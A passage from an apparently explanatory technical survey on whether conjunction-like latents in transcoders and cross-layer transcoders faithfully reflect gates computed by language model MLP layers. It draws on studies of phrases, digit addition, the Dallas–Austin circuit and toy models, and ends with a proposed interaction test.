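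The two words of a phrase contribute to a latent in different ways. The second word is the current token, so its direct contribution depends only on the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues compute this contribution for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the token's embedding by the latent's encoder direction, and they call the resulting list a de-embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it fires on surnames, mostly Polish ones. The first word contributes through attention. Its contribution is a fixed projection of the vector at that word, multiplied by an attention score that varies from text to text. If "Michael" contributes 3 at a score of 1, it contributes only 0.9 at a score of 0.3. The full name then supplies 4.9, which is too little to activate the latent.

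A check on one text can give the wrong answer for another, so the safest comparison uses the largest contribution each feature ever makes alone and the smallest total the pair ever makes together. Inputs that always occur together have to count as one. Transcoders often have several latents for the same word, and if two "Jordan" latents each contribute 3, neither passes the threshold alone, but the latent they feed into is still only a "Jordan" detector. Most transformers also rescale the MLP layer's input by a factor that differs between tokens, so the contributions need the same rescaling before the comparison.

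The activation function determines how sharp the gate is. With the numbers above, a ReLU latent has an activation of 7 − 5 = 2 on the full name. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 5 and no bias has an activation of 7, because it outputs the whole total once the total exceeds the threshold. Its activation drops from just over 5 to 0 if the total falls slightly below 5, so a small amount of interference can switch the gate on or off.

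Dunefsky and colleagues also ran blind case studies, in which they worked out what a latent does from its connections, without looking at the texts that activate it. In their comparison with autoencoders, only six of the 41 interpretable transcoder latents seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 16 of the 38 interpretable latents in an autoencoder trained on the MLP layer's input. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is what one would expect if transcoder latents tend to represent combinations that the layer acts on. The evidence is only indirect, though, because a latent can depend on context without being a conjunction. For example, a latent for French text may read a single feature that earlier layers computed.

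### Two-word phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the largest test of conjunction latents, using common two-word phrases. They found the phrases that occurred at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text and chose the 1,500 whose two words were most strongly associated. For each phrase they collected 3,200 snippets. Half contained the phrase, a quarter had the second word without the first, and a quarter had the first word followed by something else.

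They checked whether the text that most strongly activated each best unit contained the phrase, and they also measured the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random snippet with the phrase higher than a random snippet without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of average AUCs across the first six layers, for detectors that use one unit and for detectors that use eight.

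| Units | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Strongest text contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski report a mean AUC of 0.988 for the neurons, which matches the detectors that use eight Gemma neurons, not those that use one. Even so, it is surprising that neurons distinguish the phrases this well when almost none of them responds most strongly to a phrase.

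Part of the explanation is that several neurons can detect a phrase together. Gurnee and colleagues saw this in 2023 with the three "social security" neurons. Each neuron also responds to unrelated phrases, but these overlap so little across the three that only "social security" makes their sum high. Gurnee and colleagues believe that merging tokens into phrases in this way is one of the main functions of early layers. The theoretical constructions also share neurons between gates in this way.

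The AUC also doesn't test most of a neuron's triggers. The snippets without the phrase all contain one of its two words, so if a neuron also fires on "prime factors", that doesn't lower its AUC for "social security". Suppose a phrase makes up 3 tokens in a million, and a neuron fires on all of them and on 0.5% of other tokens. About 3 of its 5,003 firings per million tokens are on the phrase. Its AUC could still be near 1, but its strongest trigger would almost certainly be something else.

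Neither measure proves that a transcoder latent is an AND gate. The Gemma latents clearly respond to the combination, since a latent that responded only to the second word would activate as strongly on half of the negative snippets as on the positive ones and less on the other half, giving an AUC of 0.75. But the AUC only compares activation sizes, so a latent that adds up the two words without any gate would have a perfect AUC, and its strongest text would contain both words. The threshold check, or the latent's activation on snippets with one word, would distinguish this latent from an AND gate.

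The match rate also depends on the transcoder's training, as the gap between the two Qwen transcoders showed, so 75.6% isn't an estimate of how many phrase gates Gemma has. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents these phrases as separate features.

Their result for Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, makes it more plausible that models have such units of their own. Each MLP layer has 128 small networks called experts, with 704 neurons each, and a router chooses eight experts for each token. The text that most strongly activated the best detector among these neurons contained the phrase 20.1% of the time. With about 90,000 neurons, a layer has room for more neurons with a single meaning. The router also adds a condition, since a neuron can fire only if the router has chosen its expert.

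Anthropic's researchers found both kinds of latent in the same transcoder when they traced how their 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One first-layer latent specialized in the pair "Michael Jordan". Others jointly represented the name but also fired on unrelated concepts, and one of these responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name.

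### Digit pairs in addition

The best-known conjunction latents come from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model completes "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each latent does, they plotted its activation at the equals sign on all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99. A latent that depends only on the last digit of the first number shows up as ten stripes. A latent that responds only to one ordered pair of last digits shows up as a grid of 100 points.

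The model splits the problem into two paths. On the approximate path, a latent for adding something near 57 feeds a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a latent for a sum near 92. On the exact path, latents for the last digits feed a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a latent for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

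Lindsey and colleagues call the latents in the middle of both paths "lookup table" latents, and describe the model as having memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers. Only the exact path matches that description. The latent on the approximate path combines two rough sizes, so it covers many pairs of numbers and doesn't determine the last digit of the sum.

No two of the ten ordered digit pairs whose sum ends in 5 can share a latent, so an exact addition table takes 100 latents. However, Lindsey and colleagues say that their latent for 6 and 9 also responds when the digits come in the other order. If the input has separate features for the digits of the first and second numbers, a single linear read that fires on both orders must also fire on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, as with mixed-up names such as "Michael Duncan". Either the latent makes this error, or an earlier layer has computed features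 such as "one of the numbers ends in 6". Such a feature has the same value whichever number ends in 6, and it doesn't double when both do. With features like these, 55 latents would cover the whole table.

The same latent fires in many texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fired where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, and the model predicted an end at minute 45. It also fired in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

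That experiment is good evidence that later parts of the model use the latent's output as the last digit of a sum. Simply suppressing the latent had little direct effect on the predicted year and changed it mainly through the latents for the sum, which take the latent's output as input.

A conjunction latent's output can also serve more than one purpose. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the latents for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed the steps that multiply by 3. Other latents that detect the type of expression help the model answer 27.

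Related experiments by the same team gave less consistent results. Suppressing the latents for a last digit of 6 in 36 + 59 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. But suppressing the latents for a last digit of 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their tracing method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The lookup latents therefore show that a transcoder can learn conjunctions that the model's later layers use, but not how much of the model's computation takes this form.

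### Addition without a table

A layer can also add without a lookup table, and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B appears to do so. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" They trained a method to find a small subspace of the residual stream that carries one variable, such as the month. If the subspace is right, copying its contents from one prompt into another should change the answer predictably.

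At the last token, just before the MLP layer of block 18, the starting month and the number of months to add could each be swapped with over 95% accuracy. Just after that layer, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the result could be swapped instead. The model therefore seems to combine the starting month and the number in this layer.

The layer computes the plain sum. For six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result from month questions into addition problems, the model answered with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, the copied result gave the correct sum 63% of the time.

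Just 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons do this adding. They form clusters, and each cluster tracks the sum around a cycle of a certain length: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The cycle of 2 distinguishes odd from even, and the cycle of 10 gives the last digit. The model represents a position on a cycle as an angle, through its sine and cosine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which takes products:

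cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

For a cycle of 10, A is 2π/10 times the first number and B is 2π/10 times the second. Llama's neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two values computed from the input and could produce such products. The products have interaction terms for most pairs of digits, but none of them is specific to 6 and 9.

The model answers all the month, weekday and hour questions in the study with the same 28 neurons it uses for ordinary addition. These questions come to 288, 98 and 1,152 combinations respectively. One latent for each combination would also give the right answers, but that would take 1,538 latents.

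In three transcoders for this layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 50, 48 and 87 latents that write strongly into the subspace for the sum. Most were close copies of single neurons. None of the transcoders had enough of these latents for an exact table of 100 digit pairs, although the search would have missed table entries that write mostly outside the subspace. So the sparsity penalty doesn't always push a transcoder towards a table.

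A transcoder latent that copies one of these neurons is a loose conjunction. It adds a periodic function of one number to a periodic function of the other and fires when the sum is large enough. If both functions have period 10, the latent fires most strongly when the first number's last digit is near one value and the second's is near another. It responds to a group of neighboring digit pairs, and the model gets the exact answer by combining many latents with different groups and periods.

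Removing the 28 neurons' output lowered Llama's accuracy on addition to 23.6%. Removing the contributions of the 87 latents had nearly as large an effect:

| Removed from the layer's output | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| nothing | 94.3% |
| the 63 latents that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| the other 24 latents | no noticeable change |
| all 87 latents | 30.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the closely matching latents have strong effects, and that the other 24 are artifacts of training. But the 30.6% figure comes from removing all 87. Removing the 24 in addition to the 63 lowered performance by another 45 points, so they can't be irrelevant. Most likely, the two groups write overlapping signals, and the model can still add when either group remains. Removing only one group at a time would then underestimate the effect of each.

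The results for Claude and Llama are compatible because they concern different models. They show that a readable set of digit-pair latents is weak evidence that the underlying MLP layer contains an addition table. Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't check it for periodic neurons.

### "Texas" and "capital"

In their opening example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and the model completed it with "Austin". They grouped the important latents by meaning. The "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, the word "capital" activates a group that promotes saying a capital, and both "Texas" and "capital" activate a group that promotes saying "Austin". "Dallas" also promotes "Austin" more directly.

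To test this, researchers pushed the activations of each group of latents to negative values in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

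These experiments show that the model uses both pieces of information, and that "Texas" is a real intermediate step. It is less clear that any latent computes their AND, because the model could get "Austin" by adding. A language model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose "Texas" adds 5 to the score of every Texan city, and "capital" adds 5 to the score of every state capital. Austin gets 10, while ten other Texan cities and the 49 other capitals get 5. If these were the only options, the probability of "Austin" would be:

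| Active groups | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| "Texas" and "capital" | 72% |
| "Texas" only | 9% |
| "capital" only | 2% |

The probabilities look like an AND gate, although the two groups only add to the scores, with zero interaction. The additive account also predicts the experimental results, in which the model names other capitals without "Texas" and something else connected with Texas without "capital".

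The "say Austin" latents could still be real conjunctions, since they receive input from both groups and weaken when either is suppressed. But a latent that fires on either input alone, and more strongly on both, would behave the same way. Comparing each group's contribution with the threshold would distinguish the two cases, as would measuring the latents with each group absent and with both absent. The published suppressions set a group to a negative value instead of removing it, so the interaction term can't be computed directly from them.

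### Conjunctions computed by attention

Some conjunctions never pass through a transcoder latent. Lindsey and colleagues compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The answer depends on the operation (opposite), the word it applies to and the language, and they could change each one separately. When they replaced the "opposite" latents with "synonym" latents from an English prompt, at about six times their normal strength, the model gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt.

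The model mostly works in stages instead of using a separate latent for each combination of operation, word and language, which would be very wasteful. Latents shared between languages represent the idea of saying "large", and separate latents that track the language then help to select "large", "grand" or the Chinese word. Of the 27 latents in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts.

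The step that combines "opposite" with "small" seems to depend on attention. Lindsey and colleagues report that the "opposite" latents influence the answer by changing what attention heads attend to. An attention head multiplies how much it attends to a word by the information it copies from that word. If "opposite" controls the first factor and "small" the second, the head's output is large only when both are present, so the head acts as an AND gate. Their graphs hold each prompt's attention pattern fixed, so they can't show how this gate works, and nothing in a transcoder's training on MLP layers would lead it to learn a latent for the gate.

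## Conjunction latents for gates the layer does not compute

A transcoder can also have a conjunction latent where the layer has no gate. Each active latent adds to the sparsity penalty, so the penalty can be smaller when one latent represents two features together than when two latents represent them separately. This is true even if the layer only adds the two features' effects.

### Two solutions for a layer that adds

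Suppose a layer writes the vector u when feature a is present and the vector v when feature b is present. Its output is a·u + b·v, so its interaction term is zero. Solution A has one latent for each feature:

- ReLU(a) writes u.
- ReLU(b) writes v.

Solution B has three latents:

- ReLU(a − b), "a and not b", writes u.
- ReLU(b − a), "b and not a", writes v.
- ReLU(a + b − 1), "both", writes u + v.

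| Input (a, b) | Layer's output | Active latents in A | Active latents in B | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | u | 1 | 1 | u |
| (0, 1) | v | 1 | 1 | v |
| (1, 1) | u + v | 2 | 1 | u + v |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5u + 0.5v | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When each feature is either fully present or absent, both solutions match the layer exactly, but B is sparser. If a and b are each present on 5% of tokens and occur together on 2%, A has an L0 of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. B has one active latent whenever at least one feature is present, so its L0 is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.08. Any penalty on the number of active latents favors B, provided the transcoder has a third latent available.

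The "both" latent looks like an AND gate to any check that examines one latent at a time. It stays off for either feature alone, its strongest examples all contain both features, and its own interaction term is 1. Suppressing it would change the model's behavior too, because later layers do read u and v. But B's other two latents each have an interaction term of −1, since each fires for one feature alone and not for both. Multiplying each term by what its latent writes gives

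−u − v + (u + v) = 0

The interaction terms cancel, as they must if B matches the layer. A single conjunction latent therefore does not show that the layer computes the AND of a and b. To check that, a researcher has to add up the interaction terms of all the latents that read a or b.

The solutions differ when features vary in strength. At (0.5, 0.5), the layer writes half of u and half of v, but B writes nothing. For strengths a and b between 0 and 1, B's output is too small along both u and v by the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, so the error is zero if either feature is absent or at full strength. Replacing ReLU(a + b − 1) with min(a, b) would remove the error, but no single latent can compute a minimum.

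Varying strengths also reduce the saving, because "a and not b" stays on whenever a is the stronger feature. If the two strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, B uses 1.5 latents on average when both features are present, compared with 2 for A. B's mean squared error on those tokens is 1/12 if u and v have length 1 and are at right angles. With plain ReLU latents and a penalty of λ for each active latent, B has the lower loss only if λ is above 1/6. Invented conjunctions are therefore most likely for features that are close to binary, such as the identity of the current word.

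### When an invented conjunction displaces a real one

A latent for a real gate that writes w on a fraction f of tokens lowers the average loss by f·(‖w‖² − λ). A latent for an invented conjunction means one fewer active latent on every token that has both features, which lowers the loss by f·λ if those tokens are a fraction f of the total. Raising the penalty λ reduces the benefit of real gates and increases that of invented ones, and for the same f the two are equal when λ is half of ‖w‖². When λ is a quarter of ‖w‖², an invented conjunction lowers the loss more than a real gate that occurs less than a third as often. A transcoder with limited width could therefore leave out a rare gate that the layer computes and keep a common conjunction that it doesn't.

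Solution B gets harder to use when a feature has many partners. Suppose the transcoder has one latent for "a and b" and another for "a and c". If all three features are present, both latents fire and the output contains u twice. Solution B works best when the partners of a never occur together, as with the different surnames that can follow "Michael". A transcoder could have a latent for each common full name, which also writes the layer's ordinary response to "Michael". A separate "Michael" latent would fire only when none of those surnames follows.

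### Composed features in autoencoders

Researchers first raised this problem for sparse autoencoders. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) considers an autoencoder with three latents for three features, two of which are common and often occur together. The loss may be lowest when one latent represents the first common feature alone, one represents the second alone, and one represents both together, leaving no latent for the rare feature. A commenter on the post wrote out encoder weights and biases for the three latents, and they are the same as those in Solution B.

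Till used the idea to explain why wider autoencoders find more specific latents. Anthropic's researchers found that a narrow autoencoder had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while a wider one had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model itself has many such fine-grained features. Till argued that it may have only ordinary ones, such as "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology", and that the autoencoder combines them. One commenter added that an autoencoder of unlimited width could give every input its own latent and achieve perfect reconstruction at an L0 of 1, while discarding all the structure in the data.

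Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on inputs that combine one of two "x" features with one of two "y" features, like a color and a shape. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, and autoencoders learned to reconstruct the compressed inputs. When the strengths of the two features were independent, the autoencoders almost always learned pairs instead of single features. Till had proposed a penalty on latents with similar decoder directions, since u + v has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with u if u and v are orthogonal and equally long. Anders and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty, and neither helped.

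A commenter objected that pairs were a natural description of this data. Every input contained one x and one y feature, so the main directions of variation in the compressed space were the pairs themselves. Anders agreed that the first dataset, where the two strengths were always equal, had this flaw, and said the objection made the second result much less surprising.

The team also tried a version in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. The autoencoders found the single features more often, but still not reliably. The penalty probably didn't cause the remaining failures. It is on the sum of the activations, and with strengths uniform between 0 and 1, that sum averages about 0.63 for single-feature latents and 0.77 for pair latents if both reconstruct the data perfectly. Training seems to have missed the solution with the lower penalty, and Till noticed signs of the same problem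 in the first dataset.

How much mixing occurs also depends on the L0 the researcher chooses. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. When L0 was too low, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features, and when it was too high, many latents were still correct. This fits the two-feature example, where a transcoder allowed an L0 of 0.10 does not need Solution B. But nobody knows the right L0 for a real layer, and a penalty on each active latent favors a lower one.

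In language models the evidence is less direct. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether the latents for a combination are the union of the latents for its parts. They were in toy data with independent features, as long as the autoencoder was wide enough. In language models, Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to a noun and counted how many of the noun's latents switched off. Some did, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and the team concluded that latents in natural text don't combine this simply. Solution B would produce the same pattern, because adding b switches off "a and not b". But the model itself may represent a noun differently after an adjective, so the result doesn't show that the autoencoder caused the change.

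Training can discourage composed latents. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes latents that break down into others. On GPT-2 large, the resulting latents were more specific to single concepts by two separate measures, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

In a transcoder, composed latents also give a false account of what the layer computes.

### A repeated data point

Olah produced such a false account in a trained transcoder. The layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

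y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each coordinate is randomly set either to zero or to a random value between −1 and 1. When Olah trained a transcoder on this data, it learned almost exactly the layer's own neurons, two for each coordinate. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same point, p, which is 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 in the rest.

The transcoder now learned an extra latent that fires on p and writes p. Its contribution to the output has the form

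p · ReLU(s·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − t)

where s is a scale and t a threshold. This is a conjunction of three coordinates, although the layer handles each coordinate separately and has no special response to p.

The encoder directions of the latents for the first three coordinates also rotated, so that these latents no longer fired on p. For example, ReLU(x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2) outputs 1 when only x₁ is 1, and 0 when all three are 1. It has the same role as "a and not b" in Solution B. A latent like this is wrong on other inputs. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, it outputs 1.5 instead of 1.

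According to Olah, a transcoder memorizes a point that the layer doesn't only if the point repeats in the transcoder's training data and the training penalizes active latents. When Olah varied both the repetition and the penalty, their product determined whether memorizing latents formed. The two-feature example shows why. On p, copying the layer's own neurons would take three active latents and memorizing takes one, so memorizing lowers the penalty by 2λ. Since p makes up a fraction f of inputs, the average reduction is 2·f·λ, which is proportional to the product of repetition and penalty.

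Neither condition depends on what the layer computes, and text easily meets the first because names, stock phrases and legal boilerplate recur constantly. A latent for "social security" could therefore reflect a gate in the layer or just the frequency of the phrase. Olah points out that language models very likely memorize some data themselves, and a latent for such data would be accurate. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims, but the note does show that a single ReLU step gives a transcoder enough freedom to represent a gate the layer does not compute. In this example, training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output mostly removed the memorizing latent.

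How often this happens in real transcoders is unknown. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents without a matching neuron vary more between training runs and stay closer to their random starting values, as one would expect if many of them reflect the training process more than the layer. *Sparse Transformer* allows a direct comparison between latents and neurons. In its small language model, exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active on a token, and the transcoder had the same width and L0. The transcoder's reconstruction error was only about 1%, yet the cosine similarity between a neuron's true output direction and the closest one in the transcoder averaged 0.709. The study doesn't establish whether composed latents cause this mismatch, but it shows that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs almost exactly while using noticeably different output directions.

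### Skipping a step between layers

A cross-layer transcoder has another way to replace real gates with invented ones, because a latent in an early layer can write a later layer's output directly. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this on a network they built by hand. It has two MLP layers and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with each input either +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

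ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1, and if c and d differ, one of the last two does. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the four outputs and subtracts 1, so it fires only if both XORs are true.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer latents and no second-layer latents. Four of the eight each fire on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and they write the outputs of both layers. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) fires only when a and c are +1 and b and d are −1. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs. The transcoder has a table of four-way ANDs of the raw inputs instead of the AND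 of two intermediate results that the network computes.

Cutting the connection between the real network's two layers stops it from computing the answer, but the transcoder's description of the computation omits that connection. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network represented the second step correctly. Its second-layer latents took only the first layer's outputs as input and fired only when the expression was true.

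One commenter on the work asked for inputs, such as values other than +1 and −1, on which the transcoder and the network disagree. The commenter thought a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange agreed that the test was interesting but argued that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. Two programs can both multiply any two numbers correctly even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

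Another commenter thought a single layer could represent the task faithfully, in which case the missing step might not matter. Lange answered that one layer can reconstruct the outputs perfectly "always and everywhere" but can't be faithful, because the real circuit has two steps. The reconstruction claim holds for the 16 training inputs but not for all real-valued inputs. A latent in a one-layer replacement changes its slope along a flat boundary that extends across the whole input space. The network's second-layer neuron switches on along a boundary that bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches on, and no finite sum of one-layer latents can reproduce the bends. So the inputs the first commenter asked for must exist, although Lange and colleagues didn't report any.

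### Why the loss favors the shortcut

Lange and colleagues attribute the shortcut to how the penalty counts latents. A latent that is already active in the first layer can write to every later layer while adding almost nothing to the penalty, whereas a new latent in a later layer adds one more active latent to the count. Penalties that include the size of the decoder vectors reduce this advantage only slightly, because they usually measure the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors concatenated. If each decoder vector has length 1, a latent that writes to four layers has a length of 2, compared with a total of 4 for four separate latents.

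The sparsity penalty depends only on active latents, so the shortcut can have a low penalty even if it needs many more latents in total. It probably does need more, because a shallow network usually has to be much wider than a deep one to compute the same function. In the toy network, a lookup table with one latent for each of the 12 inputs that produce any output would average 0.75 active latents, against 1.25 active neurons in the network itself. The trained transcoder was less sparse than either, since Lange and colleagues tuned it to about two active latents per input. They acknowledge that such a table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impossible for a language model.

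They looked for signs of the shortcut in GPT-2 small by training cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with about 10,000 latents per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer had more than three times as many active latents as most later layers. In the per-layer version, the counts were similar across layers, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from the activations.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in Qwen3-8B, a larger Alibaba model with 36 layers. Their method keeps the 360 strongest latents on each token and learns how to divide them among the layers. The number of active latents peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, near the middle, where reconstruction is hardest. A JumpReLU version, closer to the one used on GPT-2, peaked in the same layer. But layer 3 had 13.8 active latents, far more than its low reconstruction error would suggest,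 and the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both to early latents that write to later layers while adding little to the number of active latents. The concentration in the first layer may therefore be specific to GPT-2 or to how Lange and colleagues trained their transcoders, while the use of early latents to write to later layers seems more general.

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the length of each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers would be penalized about as much as using four latents. They hadn't tested this, but a commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. The commenter's penalty used a tanh function, which levels off for strongly active latents, which may be why the added length made little difference.

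### A license text read two ways

The shortcut can change the explanation a researcher reaches. Lange and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, continues the MIT software license with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With per-layer transcoders, the answer came from two groups of late latents, one that promotes any form of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Together, they made "sell" almost certain. With a cross-layer transcoder, the late latents connected mostly to latents in the first two layers that detect particular tokens or fire on everything, which suggests that the model memorized the text.

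The verb latents aren't specific to the license. Lange and colleagues had a language model generate 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The latents fired at the expected place in 11 of the verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented license. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these latents. Across a larger set of prompts, nearly all of its contribution to the predicted word came from the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contribution grew steadily with depth. Different teams trained the two kinds of transcoder, so some of the difference could come from the training.

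A commenter said the license example could mean only that this cross-layer transcoder happened to miss one feature. Lange replied that the loss encourages the transcoder to omit features in the middle layers, and that the team was working on more examples. The steering results are good evidence that Gemma uses the verb information, but they don't show how it arrives at "sell". Lange and colleagues concede that the model may look up the memorized text, in which case the cross-layer transcoder would be right and the intermediate steps in the per-layer transcoders would be artifacts.

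## How to test whether a conjunction latent matches the layer

A conjunction latent can fire on the right text and steer the model as expected even if the original layer doesn't compute the gate that the latent represents. A researcher therefore has to test the original layer, most directly by switching the two input features on and off there and measuring the interaction term.

### The interaction test

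The test uses a token where the conjunction latent fires, and it requires knowing what each of the two features adds to the layer's input. For "Michael Jordan", attention copies one part from "Michael", and the other part comes from the token "Jordan". The layer runs on four inputs: the real one, one without the "Michael" part, one without the "Jordan" part, and one without either. The four outputs along the latent's decoder direction give the layer's interaction term. Running the transcoder on the same inputs gives an interaction term for each latent. These terms, weighted by what each latent writes along that direction, should add up to the layer's term.

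In the earlier example, the layer's interaction term along the "basketball" direction was 2.0. A transcoder could reproduce the layer's four outputs with a constant and three latents:

| Output along "basketball" | Neither | "Michael" only | "Jordan" only | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
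| Latent: "Michael" without "Jordan" | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Latent: "Jordan" without "Michael" | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Latent: "Michael Jordan" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Transcoder total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The transcoder matches the layer on all four inputs, and its total interaction term is correct. But the "Michael Jordan" latent's own interaction term is 2.5, and a fifth of what it writes is the ordinary effect of the two names, which the layer adds without any gate. If the layer's output for the full name were 0.6, the latent would write 0.5 even though the layer's interaction term would be zero, so the latent would represent a gate that the layer doesn't have. The researcher therefore needs to compare the transcoder's total interaction term with the layer's to check that the transcoder computes the right function on these inputs, and then compare the latent's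 own term with the layer's to see how much of the latent is a real gate.

The test has to change the layer's input directly. Replacing words in the text would also change what earlier layers compute, and if one of them had already combined the two names, this layer could pass the combination on and appear to have a gate. In Google DeepMind's study of athletes, earlier layers supplied most of the AND-like response of a typical neuron. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the same problem in small image classifiers by measuring the interactions at each layer and tracking which are new. The rescaling of the layer's input also has to stay fixed during the test, because otherwise removing one feature changes the strength of all the others, which can itself produce an interaction term.

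Changing one feature from a single starting point isn't enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares two common interventions, noising, which corrupts one part of a normal input, and denoising, which restores one part of a corrupted input. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate, because the output disappears when either is lost. Denoising a single input has no visible effect, because the other is still missing, so a search that discards parts without an effect will drop it. Noising has its own weakness, since removing one term of a plain sum lowers the output too. The interaction term is the difference between the two effects:

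I = [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of noising a, and the second is the effect of denoising it.

In current models, finding an interaction term that isn't zero means little by itself. Ignoring the activation function, a gated neuron that reads a and b computes

(g₁a + g₂b)(u₁a + u₂b)

and its interaction term is g₁u₂ + g₂u₁, which is zero only by coincidence. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) works out that the whole output of a layer of such neurons is a sum of interactions between pairs of features. So the size of the term matters, and a sensible baseline is the term for control pairs, such as "Michael" with surnames that mean nothing special after it.

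### Published measurements of interactions

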